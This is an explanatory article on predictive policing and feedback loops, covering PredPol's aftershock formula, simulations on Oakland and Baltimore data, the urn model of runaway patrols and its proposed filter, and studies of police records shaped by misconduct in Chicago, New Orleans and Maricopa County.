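# Predictive policing and runaway feedback loops in crime prediction

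## How crime prediction software works, and the Oakland drug arrest simulation

Predictive policing uses statistical software to forecast, from past crime records, where crime will occur or who will be involved. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when police will record crime, usually for small squares on a map. Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals as likely to commit a crime or be the victim of one. For Chicago's Strategic Subject List, for example, an algorithm picked out people at risk of shooting someone or being shot (The Markup, 2021).

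PredPol, the product at the center of most of the debate, is place-based. It grew out of research at the University of California, Los Angeles, and came out in 2011. Its maker, also called PredPol at first, changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. In 2023, the police technology firm SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving Geolitica's customers to its own platform, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

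Crimes get into police records by two routes. A reported incident is one that a victim or witness told the police about. A discovered incident is there because an officer was on the spot to see it. Most burglary records start with a call from the victim. Drug possession has no victim to call, so police mostly find it themselves, and they find it where they happen to be. That dependence makes a feedback loop possible:

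1. The software ranks places by their past recorded crime.
2. Commanders send patrols to the places at the top.
3. Officers there see and record offenses that would have gone unseen elsewhere.
4. The new records enter the data, and the next forecast ranks the same places higher still.

People who cite this loop often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence: that skewed records produce skewed forecasts, that feedback makes the skew grow, and that this happened in cities that used the software. A simulation can support the first two claims but cannot establish what happened in a city.

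### The aftershock formula

PredPol's method comes from seismology, where an earthquake raises the chance of further quakes nearby for a while. Burglars, too, often return to a street where they have just succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, published the crime version, an epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model. It divides a city into squares 150 meters on a side, about a city block, and gives each one an expected number of crimes per day:

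rate = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω·time since each past crime)

μ is the square's background crime rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records. The sum runs over past crimes in the square. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast that effect fades. In the Los Angeles trials, the software updated these estimates every night and mapped the 20 squares with the highest predicted crime rates for officers to visit when they had time.

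For example, in a square with μ = 0.10 (one crime every ten days), θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, a new crime immediately raises the forecast by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to 0.16. After five days the exponential term has shrunk to about 0.37, so the extra 0.06 has fallen to 0.022 and the forecast to about 0.12. Summed over all future days, the extra comes to 0.3 crimes, which is θ. The crime also stays in the 365-day window used to calculate μ, where it can raise μ by up to 1/365, or roughly 0.003 crimes a day, for a year.

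The formula has no term for patrols or for how police learned of a crime, so a break-in that a homeowner phoned in raises the forecast by the same amount as an offense that an officer noticed from a parked car.

### Two simulations on Oakland's drug records

The formula was public, so outsiders could run it. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied it to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Kristian Lum was lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which studies human rights violations, and William Isaac was a doctoral student in political science.

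Bias in crime records is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare them with. There is no good way around this for burglary or assault at the neighborhood level, but rough estimates are possible for drug use because public health researchers ask people about it. Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated set of residents whose demographic makeup matches the real city's. This gave them an estimated number of drug users for every square.

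The map of drug arrests differed greatly from the map of estimated drug use. In 2010, police made drug arrests mainly in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and along International Boulevard. These areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mostly with population.

Because the estimate is based on a national survey and Oakland's mix of residents, it cannot identify a district where drug use was heavier than that mix would predict. Lum and Isaac concede that national figures will not fit Oakland perfectly. They argue that the survey is still a better guide than police records, because it was designed to get a representative sample and people have more reason to hide drug use from the police than from a health interviewer.

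They then ran the aftershock model for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square. According to Isaac and Lum's October 2016 slides, also titled *To Predict and Serve?*, each forecast used the previous six months of records. The model would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same across the racial groups. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

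Lum and Isaac fed the model the records that Oakland officers actually made in 2011, regardless of which squares it had flagged the day before, so simulated patrols could not add to the data and their result involves no feedback. They showed that the model reproduces the pattern in the records and exaggerates it. Because the model flags only a handful of squares each day, places with more records than the rest can end up with nearly all of the extra patrols.

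In a separate run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by raising the number of crimes observed that day by 20% wherever the model sent patrols and including the additional crimes in later forecasts. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, describes the rule slightly differently, as a 20% chance of discovering additional crimes. They tracked the ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted squares to the rate everywhere else. This ratio diverged from the one in the run without the added crimes, as the model placed more and more of the city's expected drug crime in the squares it was already targeting.

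Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% figure and did not measure it in Oakland or anywhere else. They wanted to see what would follow if officers under pressure to be productive looked for arrests while on patrol. The simulation therefore supports only the claim that if patrols find extra crime and it goes into the data, the aftershock model will amplify it. The size of the effect in practice remains unknown, and so does its direction, because patrols may also deter offenders. If a burglar sees a police car and goes home, no crime is recorded and the square's forecast falls. PredPol's developers were counting on this deterrence, and in their Los Angeles field trials they reported less crime where officers spent more time. One simulated year also cannot show whether the loop eventually levels off. The mathematical proof of runaway feedback came in 2018.

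### What Oakland did

Oakland police never used these forecasts to direct patrols. Accounts that say PredPol sent officers into the city's Black neighborhoods are wrong. Lum's summary for HRDAG, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, describes what would have happened "if this algorithm actually had been used."

Oakland came close to buying PredPol. According to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, Tim Birch, head of research and planning for the Oakland police, came across the software at a conference in the fall of 2014 and persuaded the mayor to earmark $150,000 for it over two years. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, thought using it could single out certain neighborhoods and lose the department whatever trust it had. Birch came to agree and withdrew the request in April 2015. Lum and Isaac published their study eighteen months later, so it cannot have been the reason.

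In November 2016, Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reported that the city's budget that year still included $75,000 for predictive policing software, after the request for it had ended. The chair of the city's privacy commission said that Oakland had not acquired PredPol but might still do so. At the end of December, the police department announced that the purchase was canceled, according to Oakland Privacy's *PredPol Software Purchase Canceled* (2017). The city council voted unanimously to ban the technology in January 2021, the digital rights group EFF reported. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) defines the technology to include both place-based and person-based prediction, but exempts software that only maps past crime.

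### Objections to the study, and the replies

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, told Oakland North that Lum and Isaac had used the wrong data. He said PredPol used crime reports of break-ins, robberies and assaults, not drug arrests, which can end without a charge or conviction. Sean Malinowski, a Los Angeles police official who had worked with the developers, told Motherboard that PredPol left out arrest data to prevent a "self-fulfilling prophecy."

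In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the Oakland data covered all recorded drug incidents, including those that led to no arrest, and that the article had simplified the description for general readers. This resolves the question of arrests, but a wider problem remains because officers usually have to find drug offenses themselves, whether or not an arrest follows, while a burglary report usually begins with the victim. Lum replies that every kind of police record is skewed somehow, if not by patrols then by uneven reporting from the public. That is plausible, but the size and even the direction of the skew could differ a good deal from one crime to another, and the Oakland figures measure it only for drugs.

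Isaac and Lum say they chose drug crime, which PredPol said it did not forecast, because it was the only offense with an independent measure, the survey, to check the records against. They also doubted that the exclusion would last. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, they replied to the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who had called their study "hypothetical," by pointing to a federal crime forecasting contest with over $1.2 million in prizes. One of its categories, "street crime," included drug offenses, and a team led by George Mohler, a co-founder of PredPol, was among the winners.

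PredPol's history with drug crime is mixed. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) quotes a July 23, 2012, sales email to the San Francisco police that lists "drug crime" among the crimes "we predict." Better evidence comes from millions of PredPol forecasts that reporters found on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined the forecasts for 38 agencies and found four that had used the software to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021: Boone County, Indiana; Niles, Illinois; Piscataway, New Jersey; and Clovis, California. MacDonald said the company told new clients to leave out offenses that depend on officers' discretion, including drug offenses, and that what they added later was "up to them." Piscataway's police chief did not recall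 being told this.

So the exclusion was advice to customers that the software did not enforce, and most agencies seem to have followed it. That makes the Oakland study weaker evidence of how PredPol worked in ordinary use. Feedback was still possible, because the crime reports that departments sent to PredPol included some from officers as well as those from the public. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders acknowledged in a 2018 research paper that place-based prediction can focus on areas already getting police attention and so lead to more arrests and more predictions there.

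The strongest objection to the 200-fold gap is that Lum and Isaac placed drug crime where users live, and people do not always take drugs at home. HRDAG answers that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or at parties and clubs, and that roughly 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession, which is more closely tied to a person's home than selling is. This supports the map of drug use better than it supports the comparison with police records, because police are more likely to come across possession on the street than in a living room, and about a third of the incidents were not for possession. If street dealing clusters, part of the gap reflects where public offenses took place, and the survey cannot show how large that part is. As Lum notes, the objection does not apply to the feedback simulation, which does not use the survey. Even data that began as a representative sample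 of crime would become unrepresentative once police added the extra crimes they found in targeted squares.

### The Baltimore comparison

Lum and Isaac compared the software with an ideal in which patrols are proportional to actual drug use. For a department deciding whether to buy the software, a more practical comparison is with the policing it would do otherwise. This is often hot spots policing, which sends extra patrols to places with many recent recorded crimes, with or without forecasting software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*.

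The researchers simulated 300 days from January 1, 2019, using the city's real crime records, and compared PredPol's formula with two versions of hot spots policing. Both versions use kernel density estimation, which in effect puts a small smooth hill on the map at each past crime and adds the hills together. Officers are sent where the total is highest. The short-term version uses the past month of crimes, while the long-term version uses the past year, so that it has as much data as PredPol. Neither gives recent crimes more weight than older ones.

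The feedback arises because more officers in a neighborhood detect more of its crime. Each officer has a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, so two officers together detect 75% of crimes and three detect 87.5%. Only crimes that officers detect or the public reports go into the next day's data. Semsar and colleagues varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the chance that the public reports a crime (zero or 40%) and which crimes counted (all types, or aggravated assault only). They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times.

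In results averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, meaning that its simulated officers detected the largest share of crimes. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighborhoods in average share of police in five settings, and the smallest gap in police relative to crime in six. The long-term hot spots method usually had the largest gaps on both measures. Across individual neighborhoods, regardless of racial makeup, PredPol spread officers most evenly in six settings, and the short-term method spread them least evenly in all eight.

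The trends over time are less flattering. By the last day the long-term hot spots method had become the most accurate in six settings. PredPol's inequality between neighborhoods generally grew faster than that of the other two methods, and so did its racial gap in police relative to crime. On the racial gap in average police share, short-term hot spots policing deteriorated fastest, in five settings of the eight. PredPol was also the method whose fairness most often got worse at all:

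| Settings (of eight) in which fairness worsened over 300 days | PredPol | Short-term hot spots | Long-term hot spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between races, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between races, average police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A department that looked only at the first year might therefore pick the system that does worse in the long run. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change in a longer simulation. They stopped at 300 days because, beyond that point, real changes in Baltimore's crime would have been hard to distinguish from the effects of the feedback loop.

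With aggravated assaults alone, PredPol shifted patrols toward Black neighborhoods, much as the Oakland results would suggest. With all crime types, it surprisingly shifted them toward White neighborhoods in most settings. All but two of the neighborhoods it then over-policed most often, meaning that their share of police exceeded their share of crime, were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Some of the apparent improvements in racial fairness occurred because patrols that started out concentrated in neighborhoods of one race were moving toward those of the other, which narrowed the gap for a time. A feedback loop amplifies existing differences in recorded crime, and which neighborhoods have more recorded crime depends on which crimes a department chooses to count.

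The fairness scores may be misleading because Semsar and colleagues treat recorded crime as all the crime there was, an assumption they list among their limitations and say is untrue. They also apply the same 40% reporting rate to every neighborhood and leave out any deterrent effect of patrols. If past policing had led Baltimore's records to overstate the share of crime in Black neighborhoods, patrols that followed those records would still score as proportionate. A shift toward White neighborhoods could then count as over-policing even if it brought patrols closer to where crime actually happened.

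## The urn model: why patrols can keep returning to the same place

Lum and Isaac's one-year simulation could not show where the feedback loop ends. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, which came out in conference proceedings in 2018, worked this out mathematically for a much simpler city. It has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn, a standard device in probability theory, stands in for the software. It holds one ball for every past crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Each day goes as follows:

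1. Draw a ball at random, note its color and put it back.
2. Send the officer to the area of that color.
3. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, add a ball of that color. If not, leave the urn as it is.

The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of area A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the officer tomorrow. The area without the officer cannot gain a ball, however much crime it has. Ensign and colleagues made the data better than real police data by assuming that an officer who visits an area finds crime at the true rate. Any long-run distortion therefore comes from the feedback loop or from the records the urn started with.

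### Equal crime rates

Suppose the two areas have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so the officer should end up spending half the time in each. The urn almost never gets there. The share of red balls does settle down, but at a random level, drawn from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. The probability of ending at a share x is proportional to

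x^(n_A − 1) · (1 − x)^(n_B − 1)

The crime rate does not appear in this formula and affects only how quickly the urn fills. With one ball of each color at the start, the distribution of long-run shares is flat, so a share of 5% is as likely as one of 50%. The first few crimes found largely determine the long-run share, because each later ball is a smaller part of the total.

With a long history of records, the long-run share of patrols depends more on that history and much less on chance. The two Oakland areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379 of them. If drug crime in the two were equal, the first area's long-run share of patrols would average 609/988, or 61.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points. The share would stay near 62% rather than correct itself to 50%, because the officer would make about 62% of the visits there. About 62% of the new records would then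 come from there too, and would seem to confirm the old ones. The loop would preserve the skew in the records but not amplify it.

### A small difference in crime

Now let a visit to A turn up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to B.

The reason is easiest to see from an even split. Out of every 21 new balls, 11 are black on average, so black's share creeps above one half. The officer then visits B more often, which adds black balls faster still. In general, if x is the share of red balls, red makes up

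x·λ_A / (x·λ_A + (1 − x)·λ_B)

of the new ones, where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates. The urn can only be at rest when this equals x. When the rates differ, that happens only at x = 0 and x = 1, and any mixed urn drifts toward the area with more crime.

Always going to B is a reasonable policy for a department that only wants to catch as many offenders as possible. The officer finds a crime on 11% of days, compared with 10.5% with an even split. But the policy distorts the estimate of where crime happens, because the records would eventually show practically all of the crime in B, which has only 52% of it.

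But "eventually" can be a very long time. The two colors grow like bank balances at 10% and 11% interest. When the black count grows by a factor g, the red count grows by g^(10/11), so the ratio of black to red grows only by g^(1/11). For an even split to become nine to one, the black count must therefore grow 9^11-fold, or about 31 billion times. A department that started with 100 records from each area would need more than three trillion from B. The theorem is true, but it has no practical importance when the difference is this small and the archive keeps everything.

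The urn model becomes more relevant when the software drops old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They knew of no proof for this version, so they simulated it 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each. For the true crime rates, they used the estimated daily drug use incidents in the two Oakland areas, 3.69 and 2.82. The patrols converged on the area with more crime.

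Discarding removes the same fraction of both colors, so it does not favor either area directly. It speeds up the shift toward the busier area by keeping the urn small. With about 3.5 new balls a day and a 1% daily loss, the urn holds around 350, so each day's additions remain a noticeable part of the total. At average growth rates, the busier area's share of patrols goes from 62% to 90% in about 700 days. If the urn keeps every ball, the same shift takes about 280,000 days, or 770 years. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without discarding, but by this arithmetic the share would have reached only about 70% after their 1,000 days. In their other comparison, between the busiest area and a randomly chosen one with just seven records, the busiest area starts with 99% of the balls, so its share has little room to grow.

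Discarding balls also makes the equal-rates case worse. Chance fluctuations no longer fade as they would in an urn that keeps filling, and once an area's last ball is gone, the officer never goes there again.

*A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) describes how the same loop can arise without a computer, when officers form their beliefs from crime statistics and do not properly account for heavier policing detecting more crime. The officers end up over-policing groups that they wrongly believe to have high crime rates.

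### Adding the crimes that residents report

So far the urn has contained only discovered incidents. Residents of both areas also report incidents every day, wherever the officer is, and including these reports changes the result substantially. Ensign and colleagues weight discovered incidents by w_d and reported incidents by w_r, where w_d + w_r = 1, and assume that residents, too, report crime at the true rate.

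Each day, area A then gains w_r·λ_A from reports, plus w_d·λ_A if the officer is there, which happens with probability x. Area B gains w_r·λ_B, plus w_d·λ_B with probability 1 − x. The urn is at rest when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the old ones:

x = (w_r·λ_A + w_d·λ_A·x) / (w_r·(λ_A + λ_B) + w_d·λ_A·x + w_d·λ_B·(1 − x))

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

w_d·(λ_B − λ_A)·x² + [w_d·(λ_A − λ_B) − w_r·(λ_A + λ_B)]·x + w_r·λ_A = 0

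For the two busiest Oakland areas with equal weights, this simplifies to 0.87x² + 5.64x − 3.69 = 0. The solutions are 0.599 and −7.08, and a share cannot be negative, so 59.9% of patrols go to the busiest area. Its share of the crime is 56.7%. The same calculation for other weights, and for the randomly chosen area with a crime rate of 2.36, gives these long-run shares for the busiest area:

| Weight on reported incidents | Against the second-busiest area | Against the random area |
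|---|---|---|
| 0 (discovered incidents only) | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| 100% (no feedback) | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Solving the quadratic directly is safer than using the formulas Ensign and colleagues derive from it. Their general solution puts a minus sign before the square root, which gives the right answer only if B has more crime. With the busier area as A, it gives −7.08. Their final approximation also drops a term of the same order as the one it keeps. For the two busiest areas, it gives 65.4% and 38.2%, which add up to more than 100%.

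Even a modest flow of accurate reports stops the runaway feedback. The patrol share settles below 100%, at a level that no longer depends on the starting records. If the two areas had equal crime, reports would gradually pull the 62% back to 50%. Otherwise, the higher-crime area's share of patrols stays permanently above its share of crime, by about three to five percentage points when reported and discovered incidents have equal weight. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that this overshoot disappears only if the department ignores discovered incidents or if crime rates are nearly equal, in which case forecasts are of little use anyway. They are right, but getting 60% of patrols for 57% of the crime is very different from getting all of them.

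A real system's place in the table depends on the crimes it forecasts. With equal weights, roughly a third of the records are discovered incidents, because residents of both areas report every day and the officer sees only one area. In the 10% row, 83% are. Most burglary records start with a victim's call and most drug records with an officer, so a burglary forecast should be near the bottom of the table and a drug forecast near the top. PredPol co-founder Brantingham draws the same distinction in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, but notes that precise numbers are hard to find.

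### Filtering out the feedback

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, A will produce nine times as many discovered incidents as B even when crime is equal. They therefore propose that the department discard 90% of the discovered incidents from A and 10% of those from B. In the urn model, this means drawing a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and adding a ball for that crime only if the second ball drawn is the other color.

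The chance of adding a red ball is then x·λ_A·(1 − x), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − x)·λ_B·x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however the patrols are split, and the urn settles at the true crime shares.

Survey statisticians have long used the same idea. If a survey is twice as likely to reach one household as another, each answer from the first should count half as much. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each observation by one over its probability of being sampled. Ensign and colleagues discard records at random instead of giving them smaller weights, which has the same effect on average but wastes data. With patrols split 90 to 10 and equal crime rates, their filter keeps only 18% of discovered incidents.

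Reported incidents come in regardless of where the officer goes, so they do not have to be filtered. Ensign and colleagues nevertheless give more weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. This step seems unnecessary, because filtered discoveries and unadjusted reports each already enter the urn in proportion to crime.

They then tried the filter on PredPol's published formula, using Lum and Isaac's code. Each day the program trained on the previous 180 days of records, and the simulation picked one of two areas with a probability proportional to its forecast. They simulated a year this way 300 times. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not converge to the correct shares, even when reported incidents were added. With the filter, the forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct shares.

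The filter works on the data before they reach the software, so a department could use it without the vendor's help. The department would need to know how police learned of each crime and how likely an officer was to be there. It can get that likelihood from the forecast only if officers follow the forecast. The method also fails for places that officers have no chance of visiting, because reweighting cannot restore records that do not exist. This limit matters for PredPol, which flags only the top-ranked squares instead of drawing places at random. A square just below the cutoff gets no directed patrols, so its records can come only from routine patrols and calls from residents.

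### When patrols prevent crime

Officers in the urn model find crimes but never prevent them, whereas real patrols do prevent some. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of hot spots policing, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder. Crime was also more likely to fall in the surrounding streets than to move there. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2020) estimated the average reduction at 16%, using a measure better suited to crime counts than the older one, which had given 8.1%.

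These studies relied mainly on official records, the same kind of data used in forecasts. So on balance, extra patrols were followed by fewer records at the places they went to, whereas the urn model predicts more. This does not refute the model for every offense. Some of the studies counted emergency calls, which leave out incidents that officers discover themselves, so calls can fall while those incidents rise.

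A patrol raises an area's crime count only if the offenses officers discover outnumber the reported crimes the patrol prevents. Suppose a place has 50 reported crimes a month and patrols cut that by 16%, or eight reports. The total then rises only if officers discover more than eight additional offenses, which seems unlikely for burglary but quite plausible for drug possession.

But deterrence can also bias the records in the opposite direction, making a patrolled place look safer than it would be without police. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (Verma, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2019) models places where crime stops once there are enough police, so none is recorded. A program that treated the missing records as a sign of safety would move the officers away, and the offenders could return. The paper's method avoids this by estimating crime only from unpatrolled places and treating the others as unknown.

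*Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) models such a loop for burglary. Police respond to crime data that are slightly out of date, so they suppress one hot spot but arrive too late to stop the next one from forming elsewhere, and crime keeps rising and falling. Because the patrols follow the moving hot spots, they do not get stuck in one neighborhood. Average crime was 1.03 on the model's scale, compared with 1.2 when patrols never moved and 0.92 when ideal patrols had complete, up-to-the-minute data.

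The urn model leaves out deterrence, as did the Oakland and Baltimore simulations. For offenses that victims usually report, this is probably the most serious gap in the case for runaway feedback. The model also leaves out the possibility, raised by Semsar and colleagues, that officers may be more vigilant in an area the software has flagged. They would then find more crime per visit there than elsewhere, which would strengthen the loop.

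### More areas, skewed reports and other goals

If the urn model covers many areas and counts only discovered incidents, it would send every patrol to the area with the most crime. Ensign and colleagues expect their fix to work for many areas too, but warn that the small probabilities involved could cause technical difficulties. Semsar and colleagues contrast the urn's steady drift with their results for Baltimore, where the amplification could subside for a while as reported crime shifted to new places, then resume once patrols had concentrated there.

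*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) looked for the conditions that make the loop strong by simulating patrols sent to 50 predicted hot spots under 105 combinations of assumptions. On average, its measure of unequal over-policing between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5% by the end of the run. The proportion of crime discovered outside the hot spots, which was varied from 20% to 50%, explained 69% of the differences between combinations, while the proportion discovered inside them explained about 5%. As in the urn calculation, the loop weakens when the data include crime from places where patrols do not go.

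All of this assumes that residents report crime at the true rate, which Ensign and colleagues call one of their most crucial assumptions. If two areas had equal crime but people in one reported twice as much of it, an urn filled only with reports would send two thirds of patrols there, even without feedback. The filter would not help, because it corrects for where officers are sent, not for differences in reporting. Considerable evidence shows that reporting varies from area to area.

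Whether patrols should match crime shares is also debatable. Ensign and colleagues justify the goal with the case of a department that has exactly enough officers to stop all crime. In *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems*, Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues (2018) prefer that people who commit the same crime have about the same chance of being caught in every district. How to achieve this depends on how officers find offenders. If they stop people at random, patrols should follow population, whatever the crime rate. If they can pick out offenders perfectly, the right split depends on how crime in each district varies from day to day. In a separate paper, Brantingham and several co-authors adjusted the aftershock model to push each demographic group's share of patrols toward its share of the population. A department that mainly aims to prevent crime would instead target the places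 where an extra patrol stops the most crime.

Elzayn and colleagues also show that a program can use data from its own patrols without creating a runaway feedback loop. In their model, officers in a district catch every offender up to the number of officers present. If ten officers make ten arrests, there were at least ten offenders. If they make only six, there were exactly six. A program that makes no assumptions about how crime varies can guarantee a fair allocation only by concentrating police in each district in turn. But if daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events, a program that always acts on its current best estimate converges to the fair allocation. Crime counts in Philadelphia's police districts from 2006 to 2016 fit that pattern well, and the program converged quickly in simulations on those data.

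## Records shaped by unlawful policing and uneven crime reporting

The urn model treats every record as accurate. Real police records include some arrests based on planted evidence and some burglaries that officers recorded as trespassing, and they omit crimes that nobody reported. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) investigated whether American police had based forecasts on such records.

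In data mining, "dirty data" means missing, wrong or inconsistently formatted data. Richardson and colleagues widen the term to cover police records produced or influenced by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices. Their examples include arrests based on evidence that officers planted, false reports to the police, and statistics that commanders manipulated to look good. Their definition also covers data distorted by "individual and societal biases," which probably affect every police archive in the country to some degree.

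These faults can raise or lower a forecast. In New York, some precinct commanders talked victims out of filing complaints to keep serious crime figures low, which lowers the forecast for a place. Some officers also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas, which can raise it. In Los Angeles, police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence of whether those records reached PredPol. If they did, the software would have underestimated serious assaults wherever the errors were most common. Knowing that police records are flawed is therefore not enough to tell which neighborhoods will get too many patrols.

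### Thirteen jurisdictions

Richardson and colleagues matched the dates of police misconduct with the dates when predictive policing was developed or used. They identified misconduct from government investigations, court orders and settlements, including consent decrees, which are reform agreements that a court enforces. They traced the software through public records, vendors' materials and news reports. They found 13 jurisdictions where official findings of misconduct overlapped with the development or use of predictive policing. In nine, data from the period of misconduct were available to the forecasting system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive, and the article's appendix marks Baltimore, Ferguson, Maricopa County and Milwaukee as unclear.

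Police records may be available to a predictive system without being used by it. For Suffolk County, New York, Richardson and colleagues knew from media reports that police had some predictive system, but not whose it was. The effect on crime records also depends on the kind of misconduct. In Miami, the Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force with firearms. In Seattle, it found excessive force and expressed concern about racial bias, but made no finding of bias. It is unclear how these abuses, though serious, would change the record of where burglaries took place, whereas unlawful stops and arrests create records themselves.

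The study therefore shows that police misconduct and the use of predictive software overlapped in time, creating a risk of distorted forecasts. Richardson and colleagues did not measure how any forecast changed, and because they chose places that had both misconduct and software, nine out of 13 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. They also found that none of the legal agreements restricted later use of data from the period of misconduct, so a city could promise a court that it would stop making unlawful arrests and still use records of past ones to make forecasts.

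### Chicago's list

The evidence is best for Chicago, where arrests were direct inputs to the scores on the police department's Strategic Subject List. Police had used some version of the list since 2012, and the data released in 2017 after a freedom of information lawsuit covered 398,684 people. At least four of the eight inputs came from arrests, whether or not a conviction followed: age at the latest arrest and the number of arrests for weapons, violence and drugs. The others included gang affiliation and how often the person had been shot or assaulted.

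The Justice Department examined Chicago police records from 2011 to 2016, a period that included the years when the list was in use. It found that video contradicted some officers' written reports and that false reports had in some cases led to false arrests and convictions. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, had already found that many street stops were unlawful and fell disproportionately on Black residents. A false arrest for a weapon or drugs could directly raise someone's score.

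Police visited some of the people on the list to warn them and offer social services. One was Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the West Side, whose case the Chicago Tribune reported in 2013. A police commander came to his home, although his only conviction was for a misdemeanor. A department directive encouraged officers to seek "the highest possible charges" if someone who had been warned was later arrested.

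The research organization RAND evaluated an early version of the list. In the following year, people on the list were 50% more likely to have a contact card, the form officers fill out after a street stop, than similar people who were not on it. The list did not reduce gun violence. According to Richardson and colleagues' summary of the study, being on the list affected arrests, but the extra police contacts did not. Because arrests count toward the score, this could create a feedback loop for individuals. Richardson and colleagues did not track scores over time to check for such a loop, or recalculate them without the suspect arrests.

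They also cite an analysis which found that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, and that almost 70% of this group had high scores. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that uses age at latest arrest, and it contradicts a Chicago Sun-Times report that everyone listed had been arrested and fingerprinted since 2013. Perhaps these people had no arrests of the kinds the formula counted. If they had never been arrested at all, false arrests cannot explain their scores. The finding that 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30 had a score is more reliable, though it does not show how much unlawful policing contributed to that share.

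### New Orleans and Maricopa County

The Justice Department found that New Orleans police made unlawful stops, searches and arrests and discriminated by race between 2005 and 2011. In 2012, the city began using software from the data analysis company Palantir under a free contract that key officials did not know about. The city canceled it in 2018 after a public backlash. According to city presentations, the system drew on police reports, calls for service and field interview cards, which record encounters with residents even when no one is arrested. The Justice Department had singled out the arrest and interview card data for disparities and inconsistencies.

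The city was therefore feeding the system the same kinds of records that federal investigators had criticized, although there is no proof that these included cards and reports from before 2012. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data. They also point out that the people the system identified as victims and perpetrators of violent or gang crime were mostly young Black men, the same group that police had disproportionately targeted. They acknowledge that there could be other explanations. The overlap is weak evidence that biased records shaped the results, because police usually record murder victims regardless of how officers treat people on the street, and an accurate system might have produced a similar profile.

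Police misconduct in Maricopa County, Arizona, is well documented but has not been clearly linked to any crime forecast. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had stopped and detained Latino drivers unconstitutionally, and later reviews found that biased stops continued. The sheriff's office had no known predictive system, but four cities in the county had used or tested one. One of them, Mesa, signed a contract with PredPol in 2016 and had access to the sheriff's records through a regional data-sharing platform. Nobody has shown that Mesa passed those records to PredPol, and Richardson and colleagues say there is no current evidence of dirty data in any of the four cities' systems.

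PredPol said it left out traffic citations, so the unlawful stops might have had little effect on its forecasts even if Mesa had shared all the data. The sheriff's conduct could more plausibly have affected them through distrust. The Justice Department warned that his conduct had made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes. This would have reduced recorded crime in Latino neighborhoods, and a program trained on victims' reports would then have directed fewer patrols there.

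### The confirmation feedback loop

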